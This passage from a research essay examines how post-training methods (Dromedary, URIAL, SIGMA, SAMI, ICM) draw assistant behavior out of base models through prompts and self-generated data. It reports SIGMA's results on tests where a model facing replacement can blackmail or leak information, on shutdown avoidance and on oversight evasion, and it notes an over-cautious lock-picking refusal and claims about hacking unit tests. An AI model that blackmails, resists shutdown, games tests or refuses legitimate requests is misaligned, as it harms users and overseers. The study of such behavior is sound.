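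However, none of the five examples contains a harmful request. The refusal above combines a frame from the examples, a rule from principle 1, and LLaMA's own knowledge that breaking into accounts is illegal. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from Anthropic. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, none of which showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Models given this prompt still often avoided harmful behavior. This is some of the better evidence for selection in this line of work, because the prompt described a helpful character and the models filled in how such a character treats a harmful request.

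### Training without the prompt

After discarding low-quality answers, Sun and colleagues had 258,878 question-answer pairs, or 71% of the number of questions. If LLaMA wrote one answer per question, this filter amounts to about half a bit of selection per answer. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on the pairs with the principles, examples and internal thoughts removed, a step they call "principle engraving".

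Principle engraving is context distillation, which Askell and colleagues described two years earlier. Askell's group trained the model to match the prompted model's probabilities, while Sun and colleagues trained it on sampled answers. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that trains the model on text it writes without the prompt, so that training is more like later use.

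During training, Sun and colleagues still used a short prompt that introduced Dromedary as a "helpful, ethical and reliable assistant" and included a sample self-introduction. They also added 910 pairs to teach the model what to say about its identity. They adapted these from the project behind Vicuna, a chatbot trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT.

The resulting model's answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia passages without addressing the question. To fix this, Sun and colleagues gave it a new prompt describing an "extensive" version of Dromedary that writes long, detailed answers. They collected 358,777 of these answers, equal to 98% of the number of questions, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA-65B on them. This last stage, called "verbose cloning", is context distillation again, with almost no filtering.

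Most of what separates Dromedary's training data from LLaMA's ordinary output therefore came through prompts, whose contribution the 71% acceptance rate leaves out.

### What the training changed

Sun and colleagues tested Dromedary on two benchmarks. In HHH Eval, a model chooses the better of two answers in about 200 comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and graders judge whether each answer is true and whether it is also informative. All scores are percentages.

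| Model | HHH overall | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (base) | 77 | 71 | 83 | 72 | 57 | 53 |
| Alpaca-65B | 79 | 76 | 85 | 72 | 47 | 47 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | – | – | – | – | 60 | 59 |
| Vicuna-13B | – | – | – | – | 84 | 84 |
| ChatGPT | 87 | 95 | 85 | 80 | – | – |
| Dromedary, before verbose cloning | 85 | 91 | 86 | 74 | 74 | 57 |
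| Dromedary, final | 83 | 91 | 85 | 74 | 72 | 61 |

Nearly all of Dromedary's improvement over LLaMA on HHH Eval was in harmlessness, where the score rose from 71% to 91%. Each category has about 50 comparisons, so this is a gain of about ten comparisons, compared with about one each in helpfulness and honesty. LLaMA already chose the more helpful answer 83% of the time.

Alpaca-65B is LLaMA trained on answers by Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had already been post-trained. Dromedary did better than Alpaca on both benchmarks, so LLaMA's own prompted answers were at least as useful here as a stronger assistant's. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, scored well above Dromedary on TruthfulQA with a fifth of the parameters. On a set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 preferred Dromedary's answers to those of Alpaca and Text-Davinci-003 but ranked them below Vicuna's and ChatGPT's.

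Verbose cloning raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 57% to 61%, but slightly lowered the HHH score. Sun and colleagues call this loss a "verbose tax".

The comparison with LLaMA on HHH Eval is useful because both models received the same test-time prompt. (LLaMA's TruthfulQA figures come from Meta.) But that prompt only introduced the assistant. A fuller control would test LLaMA with all 16 principles and five examples that were in its prompt when it generated the training data.

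### Two failures on familiar questions

The final Dromedary had two faults that Sun and colleagues could not remove. When asked about today's weather in New York, it gave the city's population and land area. LLaMA, Alpaca and Text-Davinci-003 all invented a forecast, and only Vicuna answered that it had no live information. When asked "Who is Zhiqing Sun?" (the paper's lead author), Dromedary described a computer science professor in California, born in 1966, who does not match the author.

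The worked examples had covered both questions. In one, the user asks about the weather, and the assistant replies that it has no access to weather data. In another, the user asks who Zhiqing Sun is, and the assistant says it doesn't have that information and asks for more context. The distilled model therefore failed to reproduce answers that appeared almost word for word in the prompt.

The prompt may have caused the first failure as well as Dromedary's good habits. Principle 8 calls for reciting paragraphs, and one worked example answers a question about alpacas with "According to my knowledge from Wikipedia" and a passage about the species. Dromedary seems to have applied this pattern to the New York question instead of the pattern for weather questions.

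Later work supports this reading. Sun and colleagues trained a successor, Dromedary-2, from the newer LLaMA-2 with rewritten worked examples and no verbose cloning stage, and it performed better. The better examples may have made that stage unnecessary, but the change of base model makes the cause uncertain.

### How much prompting alone recovers

If the prompt produces most of the assistant behavior, a base model might need no post-training. Lin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with URIAL, a prompt containing a system message and three examples styled after answers by ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests.

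With a bare question-and-answer template, Llama-2-70B averaged 3.33. URIAL raised this to 4.74, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's chat version. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for its instruction-tuned version, but the weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33, below its chat version's 4.47. Safety scores rose most, from 1.50 to 4.96 for Llama-2-70B. One of the three examples shows a harmful request being declined, but the safety score still reached 4.88 with only the system message and the example about renewable energy.

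*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, follow-up | Developer's assistant, first turn | Developer's assistant, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
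| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, URIAL did about as well as the post-trained assistants for the two models that Lin and colleagues had also tested, but worse for the newer and stronger models. On follow-ups, it did worse for every model. URIAL's examples include no follow-ups, and adding some that do raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for Meta's assistant. Adding ordinary examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. Prompting therefore recovered much of what post-training added in 2023, but a smaller share of what it added a year later.

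Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the written rules from the prompt made almost no difference, whereas removing examples lowered the first-turn score. Much of the effect remained without either rules or examples. When Mistral-7B-v0.2 always chose its most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, it scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

These base models may have learned assistant behavior from other assistants. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out other models' outputs in the training data of newer base models such as Llama and Mistral. It treats an older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, as free of such outputs. GPT-3, the model in the Self-Instruct experiment, is older still, so the Self-Instruct result is stronger evidence about ordinary pretraining than URIAL's, even though the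 trained GPT-3 was a much weaker assistant.

### What "fewer than 300 lines" limits

Sun and colleagues count 195 seed questions, 16 principles and five examples, which they describe as fewer than 300 lines of human annotation. By their count, InstructGPT and Alpaca each needed at least 50,000 annotations. The number of lines is a reasonable measure of writing effort, and it also limits how much the researchers could specify. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a 1,800-token prompt can carry at most about 27,000 bits, and English prose carries far less. Choosing the best of 16 answers to each of 10,000 questions could convey more.

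Those few lines can still change the model a great deal, because the same prompt preceded every question and could affect the style, content and honesty of every answer. Sun and colleagues say in a footnote that the principles deserve thorough examination because they contain so few bits.

The count also leaves out where the lines came from. Sun and colleagues present their method as independent of existing assistants, and apart from the 910 identity pairs they did not train on another assistant's answers. But they wrote their examples after ChatGPT had made a certain style familiar, one that OpenAI had developed using a large amount of human feedback. A researcher can pass on much of that style in one example about the president. The count also omits the 910 pairs, the prompt for longer answers, and two sample conversations that were in Dromedary's context when GPT-4 judged it.

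Sun and colleagues left tests of individual principles to future work, so it is unknown which lines mattered most. Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that the examples mattered more than the rules. Refusals may be an exception, since principle 1 covered them and no example did.

### SIGMA: a model writes its own dilemmas

Three years later, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues at Apple and Johns Hopkins University (2026) used a similar approach in *SIGMA* to improve the safety of a much stronger model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B. They call it their "base model", but it had already been post-trained, and the method requires a model that can reason well. Instead of 16 short principles, they used a Model Spec, a document of several thousand words that explains how the model should behave and why. They used Qwen for every role in the procedure.

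1. Qwen wrote 935 short scenarios from a list of 12 subject areas and three sources of danger: a malicious user, malicious text in the model's environment, and a misaligned model.
2. Working as an agent, it turned the scenarios into pairs of dilemmas that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether someone has given proper authorization. It also wrote a rubric for grading each answer.
3. It checked each pair. The rubric had to agree with the spec and with sample answers, and Qwen itself had to fail at least one of the two dilemmas. Pairs that did not pass went back for revision.
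4. With the spec in the prompt, it wrote 16 answers to each of the 14,274 dilemmas, including its reasoning.
5. Acting as judge, it set aside answers that violated any part of the spec and kept the one with the highest rubric score.
6. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on the kept reasoning and answers, without the spec.

They used GRPO to train a second version from the same starting model, with the rubric score multiplied by the spec score as the reward.

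The most striking result is on Agentic Misalignment, a test in which the model manages email at a fictional company, learns that it is about to be replaced, and can then blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. The share of harmful choices fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests using tools, the score fell from 22.6 to 14.8. The training data contained only single-turn chats, so the improvement carried over to a different format. The subject was less new to the model, because one of the three sources of danger covered in training was a model that avoids oversight or protects its own goals. Agentic Misalignment also has only three scenarios, which Zhang and colleagues ran 300 times each.

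### When the filter has nothing to remove

Zhang and colleagues compared SIGMA with three other ways of training the same Qwen model.

- **Deliberative Alignment** has the model reason about the spec before it answers, then trains it on the reasoning and answer with the spec removed.
- **Constitutional AI** has the model answer without the spec, criticize its answer against the spec, and revise it. Training uses the revised version.
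- **STAR-1** is a set of safety examples that relies on two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues built their own versions of the first two, using 14,976 simpler questions that Qwen had written without the spec. Their version of Constitutional AI leaves out the original's RL. InstrumentalEval, in the last column, measures how often a model pursues goals such as avoiding shutdown. Lower scores are better except on ordinary tasks.

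| Training | Agentic Misalignment | AgentHarm, harmful tasks | AgentHarm, ordinary tasks | InstrumentalEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 22.6 | 76.6 | 56.6 |
| STAR-1 | 27.2 | 16.3 | 65.3 | 52.6 |
| Constitutional AI | 35.3 | 26.0 | 78.3 | 50.0 |
| Deliberative Alignment, SFT | 11.6 | 15.5 | 71.8 | 22.4 |
| Deliberative Alignment, RL | 25.1 | 16.4 | 74.8 | 36.8 |
| SIGMA, SFT | 3.8 | 14.8 | 76.7 | 19.7 |
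| SIGMA, RL | 9.0 | 14.9 | 76.9 | 28.9 |

The Deliberative Alignment row for SFT comes close to an unfiltered control. The original method has a judge discard answers that violate the spec. In a pilot, Zhang and colleagues found that every answer they tested had already satisfied the judge, so they dropped this step and trained on one answer per question. The acceptance rate was 100%, which is zero bits of selection. Even so, this version achieved about nine tenths of SIGMA's improvement on Agentic Misalignment, AgentHarm's harmful tasks and InstrumentalEval. (The judge was Qwen itself, so a perfect pass rate may also mean that it was lenient.)

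SIGMA's remaining lead is clear on Agentic Misalignment but well within the margin of error on the other two tests. SIGMA also did better on ordinary tasks. Neither lead can be attributed to choosing the best of 16 answers, because SIGMA also used different questions. A control that picks one of the 16 at random would separate the effect of the choice from the effect of the questions. Choosing one answer from 16 can contribute at most 4 bits to a training example, which averages about 2,700 tokens.

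The questions do seem to matter. When Zhang and colleagues used the first draft of each dilemma in the RL version, without checking or revising it, the rate of harmful choices rose from 9.0% to 20.3%.

### Why fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning

In Chaudhry's experiment on number problems, GRPO beat fine-tuning on filtered samples by a wide margin. SIGMA's fine-tuned version, by contrast, matched the RL version on AgentHarm and beat it on Agentic Misalignment and InstrumentalEval. Deliberative Alignment shows the same pattern.

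The prompt is a likely reason. In the fine-tuned version, Qwen wrote its training answers with the spec in its prompt, so every token of reasoning could carry information from it. In the RL version, the spec seems to have influenced the model only through a score for each finished answer, which conveys far less information. Chaudhry's fine-tuning used no comparable document.

The models' reasoning fits this explanation. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the fine-tuned model cites the spec's section labels and quotes its text word for word, although the spec is not in the prompt. Context distillation put those labels and passages into the model's weights. The RL version reaches the same decision without mentioning the spec.

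### What a post-trained start leaves of the inference

SIGMA started from a Qwen model that Alibaba had already post-trained, so its result doesn't support a direct conclusion about pretraining. Alibaba's post-training had taught the model to answer requests, reason at length, use tools and judge text, and SIGMA relied on all of these abilities. It may also have taught the model much of what it knew about behaving safely. The result supports the narrower claim that a capable assistant can follow a detailed document in its prompt, and that training can make much of that behavior persist without the document.

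Zhang and colleagues adapted their spec from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models. They used a version by other researchers and added a chapter on helpfulness. Many of the values Qwen learned to apply therefore came from outside too, since Anthropic had chosen them for its own assistant.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the choice of document matters, by changing only the spec that Qwen saw while writing and selecting answers. A version without the helpfulness chapter reduced harmful behavior most, but lowered the score on ordinary AgentHarm tasks from 76.6 to 66.8. The headings alone helped less than the full text. If training had simply brought out a fixed set of values already in Qwen, these changes should have made little difference.

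Dromedary is more informative about pretraining because LLaMA-65B was a base model. Given a prompt that specified the assistant's character, style and rules, it could write acceptable answers and refusals. This meets the first premise of the self-sample test, that the model wrote the answers itself. The second premise, that nothing else supplied the behavior, fails for everything that was in the prompt. Contrastive training on principles, which rewards answers for fitting one set of principles better than another, is an attempt to use written principles without worked examples of how an assistant answers.

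## SAMI: strengthening the link between principles and answers

Dromedary's prompt combined written principles with worked examples, so the experiment could not show what the principles did alone. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) left out the worked examples. They hypothesized that a base model already weakly links a written principle to the behavior that fits it. For instance, if the prompt asks for brief summaries, the model's summaries should be slightly more likely to be brief. Their method, SAMI, strengthens this link by training the model on its own answers, without demonstrations or preference labels.

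### What the training rewards

In SAMI, a constitution is a short list of principles, usually two. Conditional mutual information measures how much an answer reveals about which constitution was in the prompt, given the question. This measure is zero if the model answers the same way under every constitution. With two equally likely constitutions, its maximum is 1 bit, reached when every answer reveals which constitution was used. Calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so SAMI instead raises a lower bound that it can estimate from a few answers.

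This invented example uses one question and two constitutions, where c₁ requires detailed answers and c₂ requires vague ones. The model writes answer y₁ under c₁ and answer y₂ under c₂. A program then calculates how probable each answer is under each constitution. Whole answers have tiny probabilities, but only the ratios matter, so the example uses arbitrary units.

| | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ (detailed) | 3 | 2 |
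| c₂ (vague) | 1 | 2 |

The matching pairs are on the diagonal. The program calculates the matching cell's share of each column total and each row total. These shares are 75% and 50% for the columns, and 60% and 67% for the rows. The loss is the average of −log₂ of the four shares, which is 0.68 bits, and the bound is 1 bit minus the loss, or 0.32 bits. Training raises the matching cells relative to the others. If the diagonal cells became 9 and the others 1, every share would be 90% and the bound would be 0.85 bits.

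For C constitutions, the quantity to maximize is the average over j of

½ · [ log π(y_j|x,c_j) / mean_k π(y_k|x,c_j) + log π(y_j|x,c_j) / mean_k π(y_j|x,c_k) ]

where π is the model. The first term compares different answers under one constitution, and the second compares one answer under different constitutions.

The objective contains only ratios, so a model can improve on it while its answers get worse. Halving the matching probabilities and quartering the others would raise every share in the example. Fränken and colleagues report that training for too long produces "gibberish", which they prevented by making very few updates.

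Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the principles mean. A model that answered vaguely under c₁ and in detail under c₂ would score just as well as one that did the reverse. So training on this objective can't teach a model what "detailed" means, and the starting model must already associate the word with detailed answers. This makes SAMI a more interesting test of the selection view than Dromedary, whose prompt demonstrated the requested behavior.

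### The dialogue experiment

The main experiment used mistral-7b, a small base model that is now well out of date. Claude Opus, a post-trained model from Anthropic, wrote one principle for helpfulness, one for harmlessness, and an opposite for each. The researchers shortened these by hand and combined them into four constitutions. Under the constitution with both original principles, the assistant should give detailed answers and offer alternatives to harmful requests. Under the one with both opposites, it should give vague answers and disregard ethics and the law.

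The questions came from a set of conversations that Anthropic had collected, and the model wrote answers to each one under two of the four constitutions. The researchers discarded answers that opened with "I'm sorry" so that the model would not learn to be evasive. They ran three rounds of training, a simplified form of expert iteration. In each round, they started again from the original mistral-7b and trained it on answers from the latest model. They made two updates in the first round, four in the second and six in the third, using 128 examples per update.

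Before any training, the bound measured over all four constitutions was 1.27 on helpfulness questions and 1.91 on harmlessness questions, so the assumed link already existed.

GPT-4 then judged pairs of answers to 250 helpfulness questions and 250 harmlessness questions, choosing the answer in each pair that better fit the helpful and harmless constitution. Training had made the answers longer, and GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, so the researchers corrected for length. After three rounds, the trained model won 66% of comparisons with the base model on helpfulness and 77% on harmlessness. It won slightly more than half of its comparisons with mistral-7b-instruct, the developer's own instruction-tuned version of the base model.

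Fränken and colleagues later added significance tests, using a second length correction. These are the percentages of comparisons won against mistral-7b-instruct.

| Rounds of SAMI | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| 1 | 40.3 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 54.1 | 57.8 |

Only the final lead on harmlessness is statistically significant. The paper concludes that SAMI aligns models better than instruction tuning, but on helpfulness the evidence suggests the two are about equal. That is still a large change from the base model's 23%, given that the final model received only six updates.

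The starting point of 23% may be low partly because the prompt was weak. It contained the constitution and a template with blanks, but no example answer. With Lin and colleagues' URIAL prompt, which includes three worked examples, the base Mistral-7B had slightly outperformed its instruction-tuned version. Fränken and colleagues did not test the base model with such a prompt, so prompting alone may achieve some of SAMI's gain.

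### What counted as an improvement

One of the harmlessness questions was "How do I pick a lock?" The base model listed the tools and began to explain the steps. The trained model replied that picking locks is illegal in most jurisdictions and suggested a licensed locksmith.

The second answer fits the principle about offering alternatives to illegal or harmful requests, but it is not clearly better. Opening one's own lock is legal in many places, and the user gave no sign of bad intent. GPT-4 was told to judge how well answers fit the constitution, so the win rate can rise when a model becomes too cautious. In another example, the trained model was less cautious than the base model. The base model refused to give any information on pranks involving pens, while the trained model suggested some harmless ones.

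The trained model also picked up the constitution's wording. The principles ask for "detailed and insightful" responses, and the model began a pumpkin pie recipe by describing it as detailed and insightful. When asked for an actor's email address, it said that giving out personal information was "not within the scope of my constitution". SAMI's objective favors answers that are easy to match to their constitution, which includes answers that quote it as well as answers that follow it. The objective does nothing to improve accuracy. When asked about wild dogs, the model equated them with dingoes both before and after training.

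In these examples, the base model had only a two-principle constitution and a dialogue template to guide it. It opened the pie recipe with "Sure!", listed the ingredients and steps, and stopped. It declined to give the email address and suggested contacting the actor's publicist instead. This is good evidence that mistral-7b could behave like an assistant with little prompting before SAMI training, although it may have seen other assistants' answers in pretraining.

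A link between principles and answers can also be partly accidental. *ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) measured how much different principles helped instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models predict reference answers to reasoning questions. Some principles came from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's editorial policies, and others were reversed versions written by a language model. For the smaller model, the genuine principle helped more than a reversed one in only about 7% of comparisons. Rewriting the reversed principles raised this to 27%, still well below half. The questions did not test editorial conduct, so this does not contradict Fränken and colleagues' results. But it is a reason to check a model's behavior directly instead of relying on the bound, which Seneque and colleagues warn can be loose and biased.

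### Weaker writers and unfamiliar principles

Principles written by a strong assistant might carry some of its training into the base model. Fränken and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using principles about being concise and comprehensive that either Claude Opus or the much weaker mistral-7b-instruct had written.

| Model trained | Principle writer | Wins against its own base model | Wins against mistral-7b-instruct |
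|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | mistral-7b-instruct | 70.8% | 47.2% |
| mistral-7b | Claude Opus | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| mixtral-8x7b | mistral-7b-instruct | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| mixtral-8x7b | Claude Opus | 61.6% | 68.8% |

Which model wrote the principles made little difference, so the method does not seem to need principles worded by a strong assistant. But both writers were post-trained, and people chose which qualities to ask for. The larger model, mixtral-8x7b, already won 58% of comparisons with mistral-7b-instruct before any training, when it had Opus's principles in its prompt.

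Some of the gain on summaries probably came from learning when to stop writing. In one example, the base mistral-7b repeated a sentence about a jealous girlfriend until it reached the length limit, while the trained version finished in four sentences. Training with the weak writer's principles also made mistral-7b worse at first. After one round, it won only 28.8% of comparisons with its base version.

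The third experiment is the best evidence that SAMI strengthens a general ability. The researchers trained llama3-70b, a much larger base model, on 15 styles of summary and their opposites, including pirate talk, Shakespearean language and emojis. They then tested it on five new styles: satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical and sarcastic. The trained model won 60.2% of comparisons with the base model on the familiar styles and 63.4% on the new ones. When it reasoned about the principles before writing, it won 68.8% and 67.0%.

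Some of the five new styles resemble the training styles; sarcasm, for example, is close to humor. But a model that had only memorized the 15 training styles should still have done worse on the new ones. The base model could already talk like a pirate when asked. In one example, it answered a heartbroken person's post with advice in pirate talk. After training, it retold the post in pirate talk, which is closer to a summary.

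### Following a constitution and behaving well by default

In all these comparisons, the constitution was in the prompt when the model wrote the answers that GPT-4 judged. Dromedary was trained without its principles in the prompt so that it would behave well without them. SAMI keeps the constitution in the prompt during training and teaches the model to respond to it more strongly, including when the constitution is bad. The same updates that make the model more harmless under one constitution make it less harmless under another, and Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could train models to follow harmful principles. The experiments show that a base model can become better at following principles, but they don't test how the trained model behaves when the prompt contains none.

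Fine-tuning on kept samples, as in the self-sample test, only raises the probability of good answers. SAMI also uses mismatched pairs to lower the probability of an answer under the wrong constitution relative to its probability under the right one. In the ideal case, training a model on its own unfiltered answers, with the prompts that produced them, would change nothing, so SAMI's effect must come from the comparison between constitutions.

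Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, analyzed a closely related method that makes this kind of selection explicit. In its simplest form, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each answer by

p₀(y|x,c) / p₀(y|x)

and rescales. The ratio is how much more probable the starting model finds the answer with the context c than without it. Suppose two answers are equally likely under a constitution, but the constitution made the first four times as likely as it would otherwise have been and left the second unchanged. After training, the first has a probability of 80% and the second 20%. This is selection with the starting model's own probabilities as the judge. The formula describes their method, which scores answers with a fixed model, while SAMI uses the model in training and may depart from it further.

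Nam and colleagues also ran SAMI itself and, as a control, ordinary fine-tuning on answers that the model had written with the right context, here a description of a user's preferences. The table gives win rates averaged over three sets of questions. Larger models from the same families judged the answers against ones that users had preferred or, in one set, against answers by GPT-4o.

| Starting model | Prompt only | Fine-tuned on own answers | SAMI |
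|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 76.6% | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 79.4% | 84.4% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 47.3% | 45.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 62.9% | 61.1% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.0% | 69.6% | 71.0% |

Plain fine-tuning changed little in most cases, as the ideal formula predicts, and SAMI did better with every model. For the largest model, though, SAMI beat the prompt alone by only 2 points. These models had all been instruction-tuned, even though the paper sometimes calls them "base", so the results do not replicate the original finding about pretraining.

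### A base model that gave too weak a signal

Govande (2025), in *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, tried to extend SAMI to a wider range of requests, including mathematics, code and roleplay. Govande planned to have Llama-3.1-8B-Base write its own training answers, but they did not provide enough signal. (The sentence reporting this omits the word "not", but the paper's limitations section makes the meaning clear.) Govande used answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead, so the training data came from a post-trained model.

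With those answers, SAMI did improve principle-following. When GPT-4 judged how well answers fit the principles, it preferred the SAMI model to a fine-tuned one in 58% of comparisons. It preferred SAMI in 57.5% of comparisons with direct preference optimization, a common method of training on pairs of better and worse answers. When GPT-4 judged general quality without the principles, all three models won between 49% and 51% of their comparisons. In this experiment, then, following the principles better did not make the model a better assistant overall.

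The failed attempt is hard to interpret because Govande gives no measurements of it. Llama-3.1-8B-Base may have had almost no link between the principles and its answers, or its answers may have been too poor for the link to show. Reporting the bound before training, as Fränken and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations. Success with mistral-7b on two kinds of task does not guarantee that another base model can start the loop on a broader set of tasks.

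Govande did use a base model's own answers in a second experiment. Mistral-7b wrote solutions to mathematics problems under principles such as "think step by step" and "answer concisely". A program selected pairs of solutions that ended properly and differed clearly in length and wording, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. On GSM8K, SAMI raised accuracy by 1.1 points on the first attempt and 3.9 points within ten attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the step-by-step solutions raised it by 3.2 and 10.1 points, respectively.

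One reason, Govande suggests, is that SAMI's training was split between two principles, of which only step-by-step reasoning mattered for accuracy. Another may be the objective, which rewards a bigger difference between answers under different principles, while fine-tuning directly makes step-by-step solutions more likely.

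## An assistant trained on the base model's own judgments

SAMI did not try to make a model behave well without principles in its prompt. Training a model to do that requires some judgment of which answers are better, which usually comes from people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 2's chat models, which Meta trained on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgments. Each preference judgment conveys at most 1 bit, so the preferences alone could have conveyed up to as much information as 60,000 words of English.

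If the base model makes these choices itself, the largest source of outside information disappears, but people still supply the questions, the answers to compare and a short statement of what counts as better. SIGMA also used a model as its own judge, but Alibaba had already post-trained that model, whereas Wen's team, mostly at Anthropic, used base models.

### Labels that predict one another

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels claims as true or false. A claim might be that a solution is correct, or that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. ICM looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

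U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − I(D)

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and θ is the base model. The sum measures mutual predictability. To calculate it, a program puts all the labeled examples except one into the prompt, records the probability that the base model gives to the missing label, and repeats this for every example. The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognizes. I(D) counts logical contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

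The paper illustrates this with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and the same goes for claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in the table are invented to show how the score works. The calculation uses natural logarithms and α = 50, the researchers' starting value.

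| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | Contradictory pairs | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | 0 | −322 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 2 | −14 |

The third labeling scores badly because it follows no recognizable pattern. The second follows a pattern, but the reverse of what "harmless" means, so the base model assigns it a lower probability. The wording of the claims therefore determines which of two opposite labelings scores higher. SAMI's objective could not distinguish a principle from its opposite in this way.

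The last labeling is a degenerate solution. A model whose prompt contains only "true" labels will predict "true" again, and in this example the penalty for contradictions is too small to cancel that advantage. The penalty is 4 because the formula counts each contradictory pair twice. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U(D) left many contradictions, so their search also removes them directly.

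### The search

Trying every possible labeling would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually.

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, favoring those that have a logical connection to examples already labeled.
3. Show the base model the labeled examples and take the label it finds most probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
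5. Keep the change if U(D) rises. If U(D) falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search goes on.

The search can correct early mistakes by returning to an example and changing its label. It took two to four steps per example on average. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. Starting with no labels gave results near chance, because the model lacked the context to infer the task.

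### How good the labels are

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label about 2,000 to 2,600 examples for each of three tasks, then fine-tuned the same Llama 3.1 base model on the labels. The tasks were judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, judging solutions to GSM8K problems, and choosing the better of two responses to requests from Alpaca. The table gives percent accuracy on test examples.

| Task | Correct or human labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
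|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Alpaca preferences | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |

The first two tasks have correct labels. For Alpaca, the human labels used for comparison came from one annotator per example, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. ICM therefore beat a noisy form of human supervision on Alpaca.

On another task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for correct labels. Human annotators managed only about 60%, so human labels would have limited the model's accuracy.

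Fine-tuning may work despite some wrong labels, in which case any labels of similar accuracy would give similar results. To test this, Wen and colleagues took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. When the labels were used in prompts for the Llama models, ICM's always gave substantially better results. Random errors follow no concept, but the researchers suspect that ICM's labels, even the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task.

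Contamination is another worry, since the Llama models may have seen the benchmarks' answers in pretraining and nobody outside Meta can check. Wen and colleagues point out that they rewrote the GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions as true-or-false claims, and that without examples the base models scored near chance on GSM8K (48%) and Alpaca (50%), and 60% on TruthfulQA. Low scores without examples are weak evidence against contamination, though, because a base model may know an answer and still not understand the task. The assistant experiment is better evidence, because it used private comparisons that were not in the model's pretraining corpus.

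### Simpler methods come close

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which parts of ICM matter. They started with a prompt containing a few randomly labeled examples, which alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example came within 1 point of using human labels. The base model seems to infer what kind of task it faces from the examples, even when their labels carry no information.

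They then fed the model's predictions back into the prompt as new examples and made the predictions logically consistent after each round. Repeated fine-tuning on labels from this method closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct or human labels. The method never calculates mutual predictability, although conditioning each label on earlier ones probably increases it indirectly.

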